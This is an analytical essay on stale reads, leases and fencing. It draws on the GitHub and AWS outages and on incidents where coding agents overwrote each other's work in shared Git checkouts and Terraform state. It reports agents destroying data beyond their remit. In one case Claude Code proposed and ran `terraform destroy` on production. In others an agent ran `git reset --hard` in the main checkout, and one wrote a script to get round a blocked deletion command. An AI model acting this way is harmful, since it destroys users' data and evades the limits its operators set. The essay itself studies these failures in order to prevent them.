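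At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, routine work on failing optical equipment cut the link between GitHub's main East Coast data centre and its East Coast network hub, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018). The link came back after 43 seconds. By then, the Orchestrator nodes on the West Coast and in an East Coast public cloud had formed a majority without the leading node, which was in the cut-off data centre, and had started making West Coast databases the primaries. When the link returned, GitHub's applications sent their writes to the West Coast databases.

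The East Coast databases held a few seconds of writes that had never reached the West, including 954 writes on one of the busiest clusters. The West Coast databases were now taking writes that the East lacked. The two coasts may never have accepted writes at the same moment, since the applications switched only after the link was back. The data still diverged because the new primaries started from copies that lacked the old primaries' last writes. By the time engineers were looking for a way to return to the East Coast databases, the West had taken nearly 40 minutes of new data, and switching back would have discarded it.

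GitHub's engineers decided to keep the West's data and rebuild the East from it. At 23:19 they paused webhooks (automatic notifications to other services) and website builds to protect data that users had already submitted. Restoring several terabytes of backups from remote storage took hours. Meanwhile, the applications still ran in the East and had to send every write across the country, which made the service unusable for many people.

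All the primaries were back in the East by 11:12 the next morning, but dozens of replicas were hours behind, and users saw old or new data depending on which replica handled the request. The replicas caught up at 16:24. Engineers then had to work through more than five million webhook events, about 200,000 of which had expired and were lost. The service returned to normal at 23:03, after 24 hours and 11 minutes, which was about two thousand times as long as the network break.

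GitHub recovered the stranded East Coast writes from the database logs. Its engineers then had to work out which they could merge automatically and which required contacting the user. Some users had already repeated the action, so replaying the old write would have duplicated it.

### Majorities, terms and the old primary

Orchestrator uses Raft, a consensus protocol in which nodes elect a leader by majority vote. Any two majorities share at least one node, so two candidates cannot both win an election if each node votes only once. Each election has a number, called a term or epoch. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) applies the same scheme to a group of language-model agents that refine an answer together. Each term has at most one leader, and if the leader becomes unreachable, the other agents move to the next term and hold a new election.

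This allows only one leader per term, but leaders from different terms can overlap. If the leader of term 4 is cut off, it may keep issuing orders after term 5 has begun, so the rest of the system has to reject orders from term 4. The term numbers also need a single source because, as Zhu and Wang point out, ownership is no longer exclusive if two authorities can each declare themselves current for the same generation. They require consensus, or a single designated writer, only when ownership changes, so ordinary work does not have to wait for a vote.

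At GitHub the vote worked, and Orchestrator followed one set of decisions. But the vote settled which databases would be primary, not what data they had to contain. Suppose a write counts as saved once w of n sites have it, and a new primary must consult v sites and start from the newest data it finds. It is certain to find every saved write only if

w + v > n.

With three sites, w = 2 and v = 2 are enough, because their sum is greater than 3. GitHub's East Coast databases confirmed writes before any other site was sure to have them, so w was 1. Even if the new primary had consulted both of the other sites, w + v would have been only 3, and confirmed writes could still have been missing.

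Shutting out the old primary would have helped less than one might expect. A fencing token has no effect inside a cut-off data centre, because neither the database nor the nearby applications have received the new number. The old primary would have to stop by itself when it lost contact with the majority, as if its lease had run out. According to InfoQ (2018), the stranded writes occurred within the 43 seconds. If the 954 writes were spread evenly over that time, a primary with a ten-second lease would still have accepted about 220 of them, then refused writes for the other 33 seconds.

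| Discipline | Effect on 21 October 2018 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote with terms | already in use; gave one set of decisions | no failover without a majority |
| Old primary stops when its lease ends | fewer stranded writes | the cut-off site cannot write |
| A second site confirms each write | no stranded writes, if the new primary starts from the newest copy | every write waits for the second site |
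| No automatic promotion across regions | no second primary | a person has to act if the whole region fails |

GitHub chose the last of these, which seems right for its situation. Its applications could not work properly with a primary across the country, so promoting one there gained little even in a real failure. A longer wait before promotion would also have outlasted this break, but it would lengthen the interruption whenever a primary really does fail.

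ayende, in *Analyzing the GitHub outage*, quotes the view that guaranteeing consistency costs very little availability, because the loss occurs only while the network is split. The 43 seconds fit that view. But it leaves out the delay that confirmation from a distant site adds to every write on an ordinary day, and GitHub's applications could not tolerate that delay.

### AWS: a check that went out of date

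DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates a name into network addresses. AWS updates DynamoDB's DNS records automatically because the service uses a very large and changing set of load balancers, the machines that distribute incoming requests.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a Planner and three Enactors. The Planner regularly issues a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each endpoint (a name that programs connect to) and each balancer's share of the traffic. The Enactors, each in a separate group of data centres, apply the plans to Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. They work independently so that one can carry on if another fails. An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the endpoints one at a time,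 retrying if another Enactor is updating the same endpoint.

Late on 19 October 2025, one Enactor in the Northern Virginia region had unusually long delays. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events follows AWS's account.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | Plan in use at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks that plan 100 is newer than 99, and starts | | 99 |
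| 2 | keeps retrying at other endpoints | applies plan 140 to every endpoint | 140 |
| 3 | reaches the main endpoint and applies plan 100 | starts deleting old plans | 100 |
| 4 | | deletes plan 100 as long out of date | none |

At 11:48 PM Pacific time, the DNS record for DynamoDB's main regional endpoint became empty, and programs could no longer find the service. Deleting the plan in use had also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a later plan, so the automation could not fix the record. Engineers identified the DNS fault at 12:38 AM and restored the records by hand at 2:25 AM.

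Each update to Route 53 was a transaction, so the Enactors never left an endpoint with half of one plan and half of another. But the check on the plan's age was outside that transaction, and its result was correct in step 1 but wrong by step 3. The delay was enough to cause this stale read, even in a program without a language model.

The remedy is to compare plan numbers inside the transaction that writes the record, so that the plan number works like a fencing token. In step 3, Route 53 would have found plan 140 in place and rejected plan 100, and deleting plan 100 would then have been harmless. Checking only whether the record had changed since the Enactor last read it might not have been enough. If the Enactor reread the record before each retry, it would find plan 140, submit plan 100 with the record's current version, and pass the check.

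This has few drawbacks. The three Enactors stay independent and don't have to wait for a lock service, which could itself fail. The delayed Enactor has to abandon its plan and fetch the latest one. Operators who want to go back to an earlier plan have to reissue it under a new number. If a faulty Planner issued a number that was far too high, that number would block every later plan until someone corrected it.

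The clean-up assumed that an old plan was unused. It needed its own check that no endpoint still pointed to the plan, and the check and the deletion had to be a single atomic step. With this safeguard alone, DynamoDB would have run on an outdated list of load balancers, which is a much smaller problem than an empty list.

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before turning them back on. It also promised further protections against incorrect plans but did not describe them.

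### When many leases expire together

The failure spread to EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, through leases. A management program holds a lease on each physical server and has to check the server's state every few minutes to keep the lease. Those checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out while it was unreachable. Existing virtual machines kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

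When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out. It queued them again, which made the queue longer. At 4:14 AM engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the program's hosts to clear the queues. All leases were back at 5:28, about three hours after the DNS repair, so restoring them took longer than the DNS fault had lasted.

An agent system that keeps its leases in one database has the same weakness. If the database is down for longer than the lease, every agent loses its lease at about the same time, and they all try to get it back when the database returns. Random delays between retries and a cap on simultaneous requests would help, though some agents would wait longer than they need to.

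### Agents that act on an old fact

Backslash Security tested a simple equivalent of the delayed Enactor. It let Claude Code read a fact, changed the fact without telling the agent, and then asked the agent to act. Across four set-ups and two models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the agent acted on the old value. In one set-up it wiped a production database. In another it put a password that was no longer valid into a deployment script.

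The company sells protection for such systems and built the set-ups to produce this failure. The results therefore do not show how often it happens in normal work, though they show that a capable model can fail to reread a fact before a destructive step.

### A Terraform state file on another computer

Terraform creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from written descriptions, and it keeps a state file that records the real resources it manages. The command `plan` compares the description with that record, `apply` makes the changes, and `destroy` deletes everything in the record. If the state file is wrong, Terraform can run the user's command correctly and still damage the wrong resources.

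Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, lost his production database this way on 26 February 2026. He describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata, and adds details in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

Grigorev was using Claude Code on a new computer to add a second project to infrastructure that already served the courses. Claude advised him to keep the projects separate, but he wanted to save perhaps $5–10 a month. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to create about a hundred resources. Grigorev expected five or six. He was running Claude in a mode that skips permission requests, and it had begun to apply the plan before he reacted. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.

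Grigorev told Claude to delete only the new resources and leave production alone. While it worked, he archived the Terraform folder on the old computer, copied it over and told Claude where it was so it could compare the two sets. He thought the clean-up had finished. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the state file listing the duplicates with the one listing production. It then proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish. Grigorev had not noticed the replacement and let the command run.

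The command deleted the database and its automatic backups, along with the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the course platform. One table in the database had 1,943,200 rows. AWS still had a snapshot that Grigorev could not see, and restored it 24 hours later.

The duplicates were created because the state record was split between two computers. Each had what looked like the full record, but only one was right. The record also changed between the decision and the deletion. When Grigorev judged `destroy` safe, he was thinking of a file that listed only duplicates, but by the time the command ran, the file listed production. Like the Enactor, he relied on an outdated check, though his was in his head. A person and an agent were changing the same folder at the same time, and neither had a way to claim it.

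A saved plan would have been a better safeguard than a lock on the state file, because unpacking an archive is an ordinary file operation that can bypass the lock. Terraform can save a deletion plan to a file and later carry out exactly that plan, but it rejects the plan if the state has changed in the meantime. If Claude had saved the plan before unpacking the archive, Terraform would have rejected it afterwards. A plan saved after unpacking would have listed the production database, but someone would have had to read it to notice.

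Claude's excessive permissions were a separate fault. It could apply changes without approval, and its credentials allowed it to delete the production database. Development, production and the new project also shared one state file, so one command could affect all of them. Narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion but not the duplicates, since the agent needed permission to create resources.

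Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage. This should prevent the duplicates, but it doesn't make `destroy` safer, because the shared file lists production too. To protect production, he relies on deletion protection, backups outside Terraform and a rule that agents no longer run Terraform commands. He reviews and runs each plan himself, so the agent saves him less time. He told Rootly that a team should use separate cloud accounts for development and production, but that this would be too much overhead for one person.

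He also doubts that blocking individual commands works. He described a post about an agent that was not allowed to run a deletion command but wrote a Python script that did the same thing. I find this persuasive for production data, where the agent's credentials are a firmer limit than a list of forbidden commands.

### Two orchestrators for one job

An agent system can end up with two leaders if a scheduler starts the same job twice, or if an operator restarts an orchestrator that was slow but still running. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) considers two copies started from one saved agent, with the same identity and memory. Neither copy can tell from its own context that it is the extra one. The paper concludes that they cannot both safely act as the agent's sole continuation without a lease, a fencing epoch or an explicit rule for running several copies.

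Sometimes the duplication is harmless. *Three Bobs, One Bug Fix* (Bob, 2026) describes three instances of one agent that picked up the same GitHub issue within 29 minutes and wrote nearly identical fixes. The owner paid for the same inference three times, but the last instance found nothing left to commit because the finished fix was already visible in Git.

An email or a public reply gives no such protection. *Seven parallel-wake races in a shared-checkout multi-agent system*, by Dutch AI Agents, describes two agents that woke at the same signal, with no central scheduler. In May 2026 both answered the same prospective customer within seconds. The second agent had checked the Git history first but found no record of a reply, because the first had sent its reply and not yet committed the record. On another occasion, both tried to open the same account and stored different passwords.

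One of the agents wrote the post, so it is weak evidence, though the failures are plausible and specific. The remedy was to read the message logs and any uncommitted changes before sending, which takes about two seconds. This shortens the gap between check and action but doesn't eliminate it. The post also proposes a lock for each recipient, but the agents had not built it.

Software makers have been fixing related faults. The August 2026 release notes for *v2026.8.1* of OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, list repairs for subagents (helpers that another agent starts) that launched twice and for old records that brought completed runs back. After a restart, the system now rejects outdated workers and limits subagent recovery to the current run of its Gateway, the program that coordinates sessions. The notes show that these faults occurred, but not how often or what damage they did.

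### An old session resumes

A saved session can be days old when someone reopens it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a resumed session restores the conversation, any active goal and scheduled tasks that have not expired. Claude Code does not rerun a tool that was interrupted, and if a background session is still running, it normally opens that session instead of loading a second copy. But if a user resumes one session in two terminals, the messages from both mix in one transcript.

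The closest documented case of a resumed session doing damage is a single line in Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*. It records a fix for a lost-update bug, in which a stale agent's updates to designs and other shared documents overwrote a teammate's newer edit. This happened after someone resumed a compacted session, in which a summary had replaced the earlier conversation.

Agents can also lose track of their own work. In a Cursor forum thread, *Agent chat rolls back to a stale snapshot after idle sleep*, a user describes stopping an agent after 14 minutes of work. The next request contained the conversation as it had been before those 14 minutes, so the agent had no record of the 17 steps it had just taken. In an earlier incident on the same machine, the agent found a branch it had pushed itself and concluded that another session or the user must be working there. Replying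 to the first report in the thread, Cursor warned that a retry could repeat tool calls that had already finished.

Tests in *Resume Means Resume* (2026) caused this kind of repetition in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. A person approved a tool call, and the tool ran once. Resuming a second time with an edited decision ran the tool again with the old value. If the tool had charged a customer, the customer would have paid the original amount twice.

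Reassigning a task makes this worse, as in the following hypothetical sequence inferred from these cases. Agent A pauses halfway through a database migration. The orchestrator gives the task to agent B, which finishes the migration using a different layout. The next day someone reopens A's session. A's goal is still active and its transcript ends with the migration half done, so A applies its remaining changes to B's layout.

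The first defence is to load the current assignment before the model continues. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) applies this to rules and tools. Its system works them out again when a run resumes, so the run follows the current rules rather than those in force when it stopped. Similarly, Anthropic (2026) notes in a November changelog entry for Claude Code that the server rejects a newly started runner if its session has ended or a later work order has replaced the runner's own.

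A check at the start can go out of date, as the Enactor's did, so the database also has to check the task's epoch with every change A submits. B has to register its new epoch in the database before it reads the layout.

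## Several coding agents in one Git checkout

Many coding agents share a directory on a developer's disk, where any program can overwrite any file. They have no database that could refuse a write from a stale agent.

The directory the agents share is usually a Git checkout. Git records a project as a series of commits, each a saved state of all the files. A branch is a name for the latest commit in one line of work, and a checkout holds the files of one commit, ready for editing. *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents* (Mikhalev, 2026) says that most set-ups start several agents in one checkout because the developer already has it open. Those agents share other state as well as the files.

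| Shared part | What it holds | How one agent can disturb another |
|---|---|---|
| Working files | the files on disk, with any edits nobody has committed | overwriting, resetting or replacing them |
| Index, or staging area | the file contents that the next commit will record | adding a file just before someone else commits |
| HEAD | the current branch, which receives the next commit | switching to a different branch |
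| Stash | a stack of uncommitted edits that someone has set aside | setting aside or restoring someone else's edits |

Agents sharing a checkout can easily misuse the stash. Suppose agent A wants a clean directory for a test and runs `git stash`. This also removes agent B's uncommitted edits from the working directory. If B then stashes something, A's `git stash pop` brings back B's entry, because the command restores the newest entry regardless of who made it.

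### How one agent commits another agent's file

An agent saves its work in two steps. `git add` copies a file's contents into the index, and `git commit` records whatever the index contains at that moment.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Changes waiting in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adds `a1.py` | | `a1.py` |
| 2 | | adds `b1.py` | `a1.py`, `b1.py` |
| 3 | commits | | none; A's commit contains both files |
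| 4 | | tries to commit, finds nothing to commit | none |

A's commit contains work that its message does not describe, although no text is lost. Anyone who later reverts the commit also removes B's change, and if B had staged something unfinished, A has now published it. If A stages a second file between steps 3 and 4, B's commit records that file under B's name and message. Neither result could occur if the agents worked one after the other, because each would commit only its own files.

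Git locks the index for only one command at a time. According to Git's documentation, a command that changes the index creates a file called `index.lock`, writes the new contents into it and renames it to `index`. Creating the lock file fails if it already exists, so two commands cannot write the index at once. Other processes can still read the index during the lock, and they see either the old contents or the new. If the command holding the lock exits early, Git removes the lock file.

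Git's lock file keeps the index intact, provided no agent deletes the file while a command still needs it. But `git add` releases the lock when it finishes, and `git commit` has to take a new one, so another agent can stage a file in between. The sequence violates two-phase locking, which forbids acquiring a lock after releasing one.

The agents can close this gap by holding their own lock from before `git add` until after `git commit`. The others then have to wait, and the lock works only if every agent uses it. A simpler remedy is to name the files in the commit. `git commit -- a1.py` records that file and ignores whatever else is in the index, though if both agents have edited `a1.py`, it records both sets of edits.

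### Mikhalev's test with two writers

Mikhalev measured this race with two scripts instead of live agents, because the race takes thousands of attempts to show up reliably. In each repeat, both scripts started at the same moment in a fresh repository and made 20 commits each. Each commit added one new file to the script's own folder and carried the script's own author name, so that it could be traced. For each commit, the script ran `git status`, `git add` and `git commit`, with an optional pause before the last command. If a command failed because of a lock or an empty commit message, the script retried up to ten times, as a careful agent would.

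The three runs took place on 5 November 2026. The two short ones had 10 repeats each, and the long one had 50. These are the counts for the shared checkout:

| | Short run, no pause | Short run, 200 ms pause | Long run, no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times a writer tried to commit | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Commits made | 382 | 333 | 1,876 |
| Commits containing the other writer's file | 19 | 333 | 125 |
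| Attempts whose file the other writer had already committed | 18 | 67 | 120 |
| Commits with the other writer's message | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Files that ended up in no commit | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Index lock failures, retried | 18 | 17 | 180 |

With a worktree each, every attempt produced a commit, no commit contained the wrong file, and no file went missing.

In the run with the pause, every commit contained a file from the other writer, and at least 266 of the 333 commits contained only that file. No file went missing in that run, so the commits contained 400 files between them, and at most 67 commits can have held more than one.

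The four files missing in the longest run without a pause are a separate and worse failure. A plausible cause is a lost update in the index. The lock file only prevents simultaneous writes, so a command that reads the index before taking the lock could write back a version that lacks the other writer's newest file.

These rates do not carry over to live agents. The scripts committed continuously and in step, so one of them nearly always had a file waiting in the index. For live agents, the rate depends on how much of the time another agent has staged changes. If B leaves changes staged for one minute in every twenty, and A commits at unrelated moments, about 5% of A's commits will include B's work. B can shorten that minute to milliseconds by running the add and the commit as a single shell command. This does not help if A runs `git add -A`, which stages every change in the directory, including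 edits B has not staged.

### How uncommitted work disappears

Adron (2026), in *Maximize Git Efficiency with Parallel Agents and Worktrees*, gives the example of an agent that is halfway through editing a file when another agent switches the checkout to a different branch. If the first agent has saved its edit to disk, Git refuses the switch when the new branch has a different version of that file, and otherwise carries the edit over to the new branch. Forcing the switch discards the edit.

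Git can't protect an edit that an agent is still generating, because the edit isn't on disk yet. Suppose agent A reads `route.ts` on the branch `fix-login`. While A generates its new version, agent B switches to `new-api`, and Git replaces the file on disk. A then saves its version, which is based on the `fix-login` file, and commits it to `new-api`. Every command succeeds, so there is no error message, but someone who notices the mistake can restore the earlier `new-api` version from the history.

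Recovery is much harder after `git reset --hard`, which resets the index and all tracked files (those Git already records) to a chosen commit. `git add` stores a copy of a file's contents in Git's object database, where recovery tools can often find it even if it was never committed. Git has no copy of an edit that an agent only saved to disk. *Why AI coding agents still overwrite each other's work* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises a user report from March 2026 in which an agent gave up on using a worktree and ran `git reset --hard origin/main` in the main checkout. The user lost about two days of uncommitted changes and could not recover them from Git's logs or leftover objects.

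A rebase can do the same damage. It replays a series of commits on top of a newer starting point and stops when one of them conflicts. *A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes an incident on 15 September 2026 in which a Claude Code session was resolving such a conflict while its subagent worked in the same checkout. The subagent appended 25 draft posts to a tracked file and reported success. The parent session then ran `git rebase --skip`, as Git's on-screen hint suggests. This command drops the conflicting commit and resets the tracked files, so it erased all 25 drafts. The subagent's 26 media files survived because Git was not tracking them.

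Git normally refuses to start a rebase if tracked files contain uncommitted edits. Here the drafts arrived after that check, so its result was out of date by the time the parent ran the next command. The AWS Enactor's check went out of date in a similar way. The team recovered the drafts only because the subagent had left a copy outside the repository. The team also reproduced the loss in a throwaway repository, using three `echo` commands in place of the subagent, so the failure does not depend on a language model.

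rulestack offers a guard script to run instead of a bare `git pull --rebase`. A guard that looks for uncommitted edits only at the start would miss this case, so the parent has to look again before each destructive step, or wait until its subagents have finished. Committing often limits the damage further. An agent that commits every ten minutes can lose at most ten minutes of work, as long as it names its files and does not sweep up everyone else's.

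### What developers report

The evidence from live agents consists of accounts by individual people or teams. These accounts show that agents damage each other's work in shared checkouts, but not how often it happens.

A post in the LangChain forum thread *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?* reports the largest loss. The poster noticed that part of a feature was missing although the build passed. Comparing each agent's report with the repository showed that later writes had overwritten earlier ones. In a direct test, five Claude Code agents worked at the same time on one repository built with Express.js, a web framework. About 24% of the intended changes disappeared while the build still passed, and one agent's login routes were completely gone.

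The 24% figure comes from one concurrent run, and the author promotes Klock, a tool that coordinates agents before they write, so it is not a rate to expect elsewhere. The more useful finding is that the build passed. A build fails if the code refers to something missing, but if an overwrite removes a feature along with every reference to it, the remaining code still builds. Only a test of that feature, or a comparison with the agents' reports, would reveal the loss.

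Koehler's *Give Every AI Agent Its Own Git Worktree* describes a milder case. Five Claude Code agents working in parallel caused three Git collisions in one morning, one of which mixed commits from two unrelated tasks on the same branch. No work was lost, but the cleanup took an hour and required a force push.

A shared checkout can work if the agents take turns. On 10 November 2026, 79 subagents of one Claude Code session used a single checkout without worktrees over about two hours (rulestack, 2026, *79 Claude Code subagents shared one git checkout with no worktrees*). Two locks, each made with `mkdir`, queued the writes that could have collided. Creating a directory works as a lock because it is indivisible and fails if the directory already exists. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the same technique.

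Unlike `index.lock`, a directory lock can span a whole sequence of commands. But it has no expiry time, so after a crash someone has to remove the directory. It also stops only agents that try to acquire it. The incident with the 25 drafts happened to the same team eight weeks earlier.

*They share a disk* (PHP Boy Scout, 2026) reports almost no collisions among up to a dozen agent sessions running at once on one machine, each on a different project. After once losing an hour to changes of unknown origin, the developer set up an alarm that recorded which checkouts were clean and reported the first change in each. Over about a week it fired for five repositories, and each time a session was doing its assigned work in the right place. The only deletions and renames that seemed unexplained turned out to be the developer's own tidying. This fits the expectation that agents with separate projects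 rarely conflict, but it is little evidence about five agents in one repository.

### What a worktree separates

A worktree gives each agent its own directory and, normally, its own branch. The command `git worktree add -b agent-a ../agent-a` creates both. In the new directory, `.git` is a file that points to a private folder inside the main repository. According to Git's manual, this folder holds the worktree's own HEAD and index, and all worktrees share nearly everything else.

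Giving each writer its own worktree stops the wrong-file commits in Mikhalev's test, because each writer adds to its own index. It also keeps a branch switch or reset in one worktree from changing files in another. Git won't check out a branch that is already checked out in another worktree, which amounts to an exclusive lock on the branch, although an agent can override this with `--force`.

| | One checkout | A worktree each | A clone each |
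|---|---|---|---|
| Working files, index, current branch | shared | separate | separate |
| Stash | shared | shared | separate |
| Branch names and records of the server's branches | shared | shared | separate |
| Settings and hooks | shared | shared by default | separate |
| Databases, network ports, caches and services on the machine | shared | shared | shared |

Since worktrees share a stash, one agent can still restore another's set-aside edits into its own directory. Hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically at certain events, are a more serious risk. In *Git worktrees are not an isolation boundary for coding agents*, Chaplinsky (2026) shows that an agent in a worktree can install a hook that runs the next time the user commits in the main repository. The agent can also change the email address on the user's commits. Chaplinsky recommends a properly isolated clone, which is a separate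 copy of the repository, and measured its overhead as about the same as a worktree's. The post appears on a vendor's blog, but it includes commands for repeating the demonstrations.

Separate worktrees or clones do not isolate what the code uses when it runs, such as a database. Suppose A's task includes a migration that renames a database column, and both agents test against the same development database. When A runs the migration, B's tests start failing although B's files are unchanged. B may then "repair" working code to match a table layout that its own branch does not have. In *AI agent collisions*, a later post on the same blog as the branch-switch example, Hall (2026) lists migrations and changed interfaces among the collisions that worktrees do not prevent, and points out that human developers had these problems long before agents.

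The remedy is to give each agent its own database and services, for example in containers, which run programs with their own file system and network. Popular AI recommends this for agents that run tests or migrations, but warns that two containers with access to the same host directory or database can still overwrite each other's work.

In *Escaping the tyranny of worktrees*, Irwin (2026) notes that each new worktree may need its own copy of environment files, dependencies, build output, development servers and databases. Merging also becomes awkward when another worktree has the required branch checked out. Irwin's company sells an alternative to Git worktrees, but PHP Boy Scout, who doesn't sell one, has a similar complaint that finished worktrees pile up, and two sessions spent time removing dead ones.

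Cleaning up worktrees can destroy work. `git worktree remove` requires `--force` to delete a worktree with modified or untracked files. In a user report from May 2026, which Popular AI also summarises, commits failed in several worktrees and an automatic clean-up then deleted the uncommitted changes. A clean-up script should therefore never use `--force`. `git worktree lock` adds some protection, because removing a locked worktree takes `--force` twice.

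A worktree does not confine the agent either. In the March report, the agent ran its reset in the main checkout. Only file permissions or a container would have prevented that.

### Why an ordinary push is a version check

Agents with separate worktrees or clones eventually combine their work on a shared server by pushing, which means asking the server to move a branch to a new commit. According to the `git push` manual (Git, 2026), only fast-forward updates to a branch are allowed by default, so the new commit must have the server's current commit in its history. If agent B has pushed to the branch since agent A last fetched (downloaded the server's commits), A's push fails. A then has to fetch B's commit, combine it with its own and push again. The push request also includes the commit that A's Git saw on the server, so the server can reject the push if a third agent has pushed in the meantime.

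This is a version check on the whole branch, so it also catches changes to files that A only read. However, the usual response is weaker than in optimistic concurrency control, because Git automatically merges changes that do not overlap. In the earlier example of the renamed function, A's second push would put the broken import on the server unless A first ran the tests on the merged code.

A forced push skips the check that the pushed branch contains the server's current commit. Agents need to force-push after a rebase because the rewritten branch no longer contains that commit. For example, agent A might need to force-push after rebasing a branch that agent B also uses.

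| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Branch on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fetches commit P and starts a rebase | | P |
| 2 | still rebasing | pushes Q, built on P | Q |
| 3 | runs `git push --force` | | A's rewritten history, without Q |

B's and A's pushes both succeeded, but Q is no longer on the branch. B still has a local copy, so Q is easier to recover than an uncommitted edit would be, but B has no reason to look for it.

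The option `--force-with-lease` restores a version check by letting A replace the history only if the server's branch is still at the commit A expects. Compare-and-swap describes this better than the Git manual's comparison to taking a lease, because nothing expires and nobody has to wait, and Git's tests for the option are in a file named "push-cas".

`--force-with-lease` is weaker when A doesn't name the expected commit, because Git then uses its local record of the server's branch, which every fetch updates. If anything fetches after step 2, the record changes to Q and matches the server's branch, so Git accepts A's push even though A never looked at Q. McCutchen (2017), in *Tools that do an automatic fetch defeat "git push --force-with-lease"*, reported that Visual Studio Code fetched every three minutes by default, which reduced the option to little more than a plain `--force`.

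This problem returns with worktrees because they share the record. As Emacs Redux's *working with git worktrees in magit* (2026) puts it, "fetching in one is fetching in all". If ten agents each fetch every five minutes, they update the record every 30 seconds on average, so a rebase that takes a few minutes is almost certain to lose its protection.

| Command at step 3 | No fetch after step 2 | A fetch after step 2 |
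|---|---|---|
| `git push` | refused | refused |
| `--force` | Q lost | Q lost |
| `--force-with-lease` | refused | Q lost |
| `--force-with-lease` with `--force-if-includes` | refused | refused |
| `--force-with-lease=branch:P` | refused | refused |

The added option `--force-if-includes` checks whether the commit in the local record has ever been part of A's local branch. It has no effect without `--force-with-lease`. Even with both options, Git does not check whether A's new history still contains Q, so A could pull Q in, drop it during a rebase, and still push.

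Naming the expected commit is safer for agents, but the harness has to save P before the rebase starts. If it reads the current commit from the server just before pushing, it gets Q and the check passes. This is the same mistake as taking a new fencing token and resubmitting old text. If agents never need to rewrite shared history, an administrator can configure the server to reject all non-fast-forward pushes, forced or not. Agents then have to merge instead of rebasing commits they have already pushed, which leaves a messier history.

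## Separate worktrees compared with a version check at every write

Giving each agent its own worktree keeps agents from overwriting each other's files, but they still have to merge their branches, and a conflict can stay hidden until they do. A version check instead lets all the agents work in one directory and rejects any write that relies on a file that has changed since the agent read it. Two research groups have tested worktrees on the same programming tasks and disagree about whether they help.

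### CAID: separate branches and a manager

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes CAID, a system in which a manager agent divides a project among several engineer agents. The manager works out how the parts of the project depend on each other and assigns a part only when everything it depends on is already in the main branch. It gives files that form a circular dependency to one engineer. This order prevents some stale reads, because an engineer who needs another's module starts from the finished version, but some engineers have to sit idle.

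Each engineer works in its own worktree, runs the relevant tests and commits. The manager merges the commit into the main branch and hands out the next task. If Git reports a conflict, the engineer who made the commit pulls the latest main branch into its worktree, resolves the conflict there and submits again. Engineers are also told not to commit changes to certain shared files, such as Python's package file `__init__.py`.

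Geng and Neubig used two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents write the missing code of 16 Python libraries, and the score is the share of tests that pass, averaged across the libraries. In PaperBench, agents reproduce a research paper. Geng and Neubig used a cheaper version in which a language model grades the code and nobody runs the full experiments.

Yang and colleagues cite CAID's PaperBench results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as evidence that concurrency mechanisms matter. A team with two engineers scored 63.3% with isolated worktrees and 55.5% without isolation, while a single agent scored 57.2%. On Commit0-Lite, a team with four engineers scored 59.1% with isolated worktrees and 56.1% without isolation, both higher than the single agent's 53.1%.

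"Without isolation" means what Geng and Neubig call soft isolation. The engineers share one directory, and the manager gives them separate files and warns them not to interfere with each other. The comparison is therefore between separate directories and a shared directory with unenforced instructions. It does not cover locks or version checks.

The gap of nearly eight points between worktrees and soft isolation on PaperBench is fairly persuasive, but the three-point gap on Commit0-Lite is not. Two CAID runs on the minitorch library passed 8.7% and 34.3% of its tests. In the worse run, the manager never assigned anyone to `autodiff.py`, which much of the library needs. Geng and Neubig's significance tests compare CAID with a single agent, not worktrees with a shared directory.

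CAID cost about twice as much as the single agent on PaperBench and more than four times as much on Commit0-Lite, where it also took more than twice as long. The gains do not seem to come from extra computation alone, because doubling the single agent's step limit barely helped and sometimes lowered the score. Going from two engineers to four raised the Commit0-Lite score, but going to eight lowered it. Geng and Neubig attribute the fall to the work of integrating closely related modules and to the manager's limits.

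### How often agents' branches conflict

GitHub data give a rough idea of how often merging fails. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) replayed the merges of 107,026 pull requests from five coding agents and found that 27.67% conflicted with their target branch. The median conflicting pull request had conflicts in two files.

The sample behind that rate contains only unmerged agent pull requests, because Git keeps no record of conflicts that developers resolve before a merge. The rate for all agent pull requests is probably lower, since requests with conflicts are more likely to stay unmerged. The sample also lacks a human baseline from the same repositories. Ogenrwot and Businge mention an earlier study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, so frequent conflicts are not unique to agents.

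Larger requests conflicted much more often. About 10% of the smallest requests, with a median of two changed lines, conflicted, compared with nearly 30% at a median of 25 lines. The rate levelled off at 32–33% for somewhat larger requests. An agent that merges small changes often should therefore meet fewer conflicts per merge, and each should be easier to resolve.

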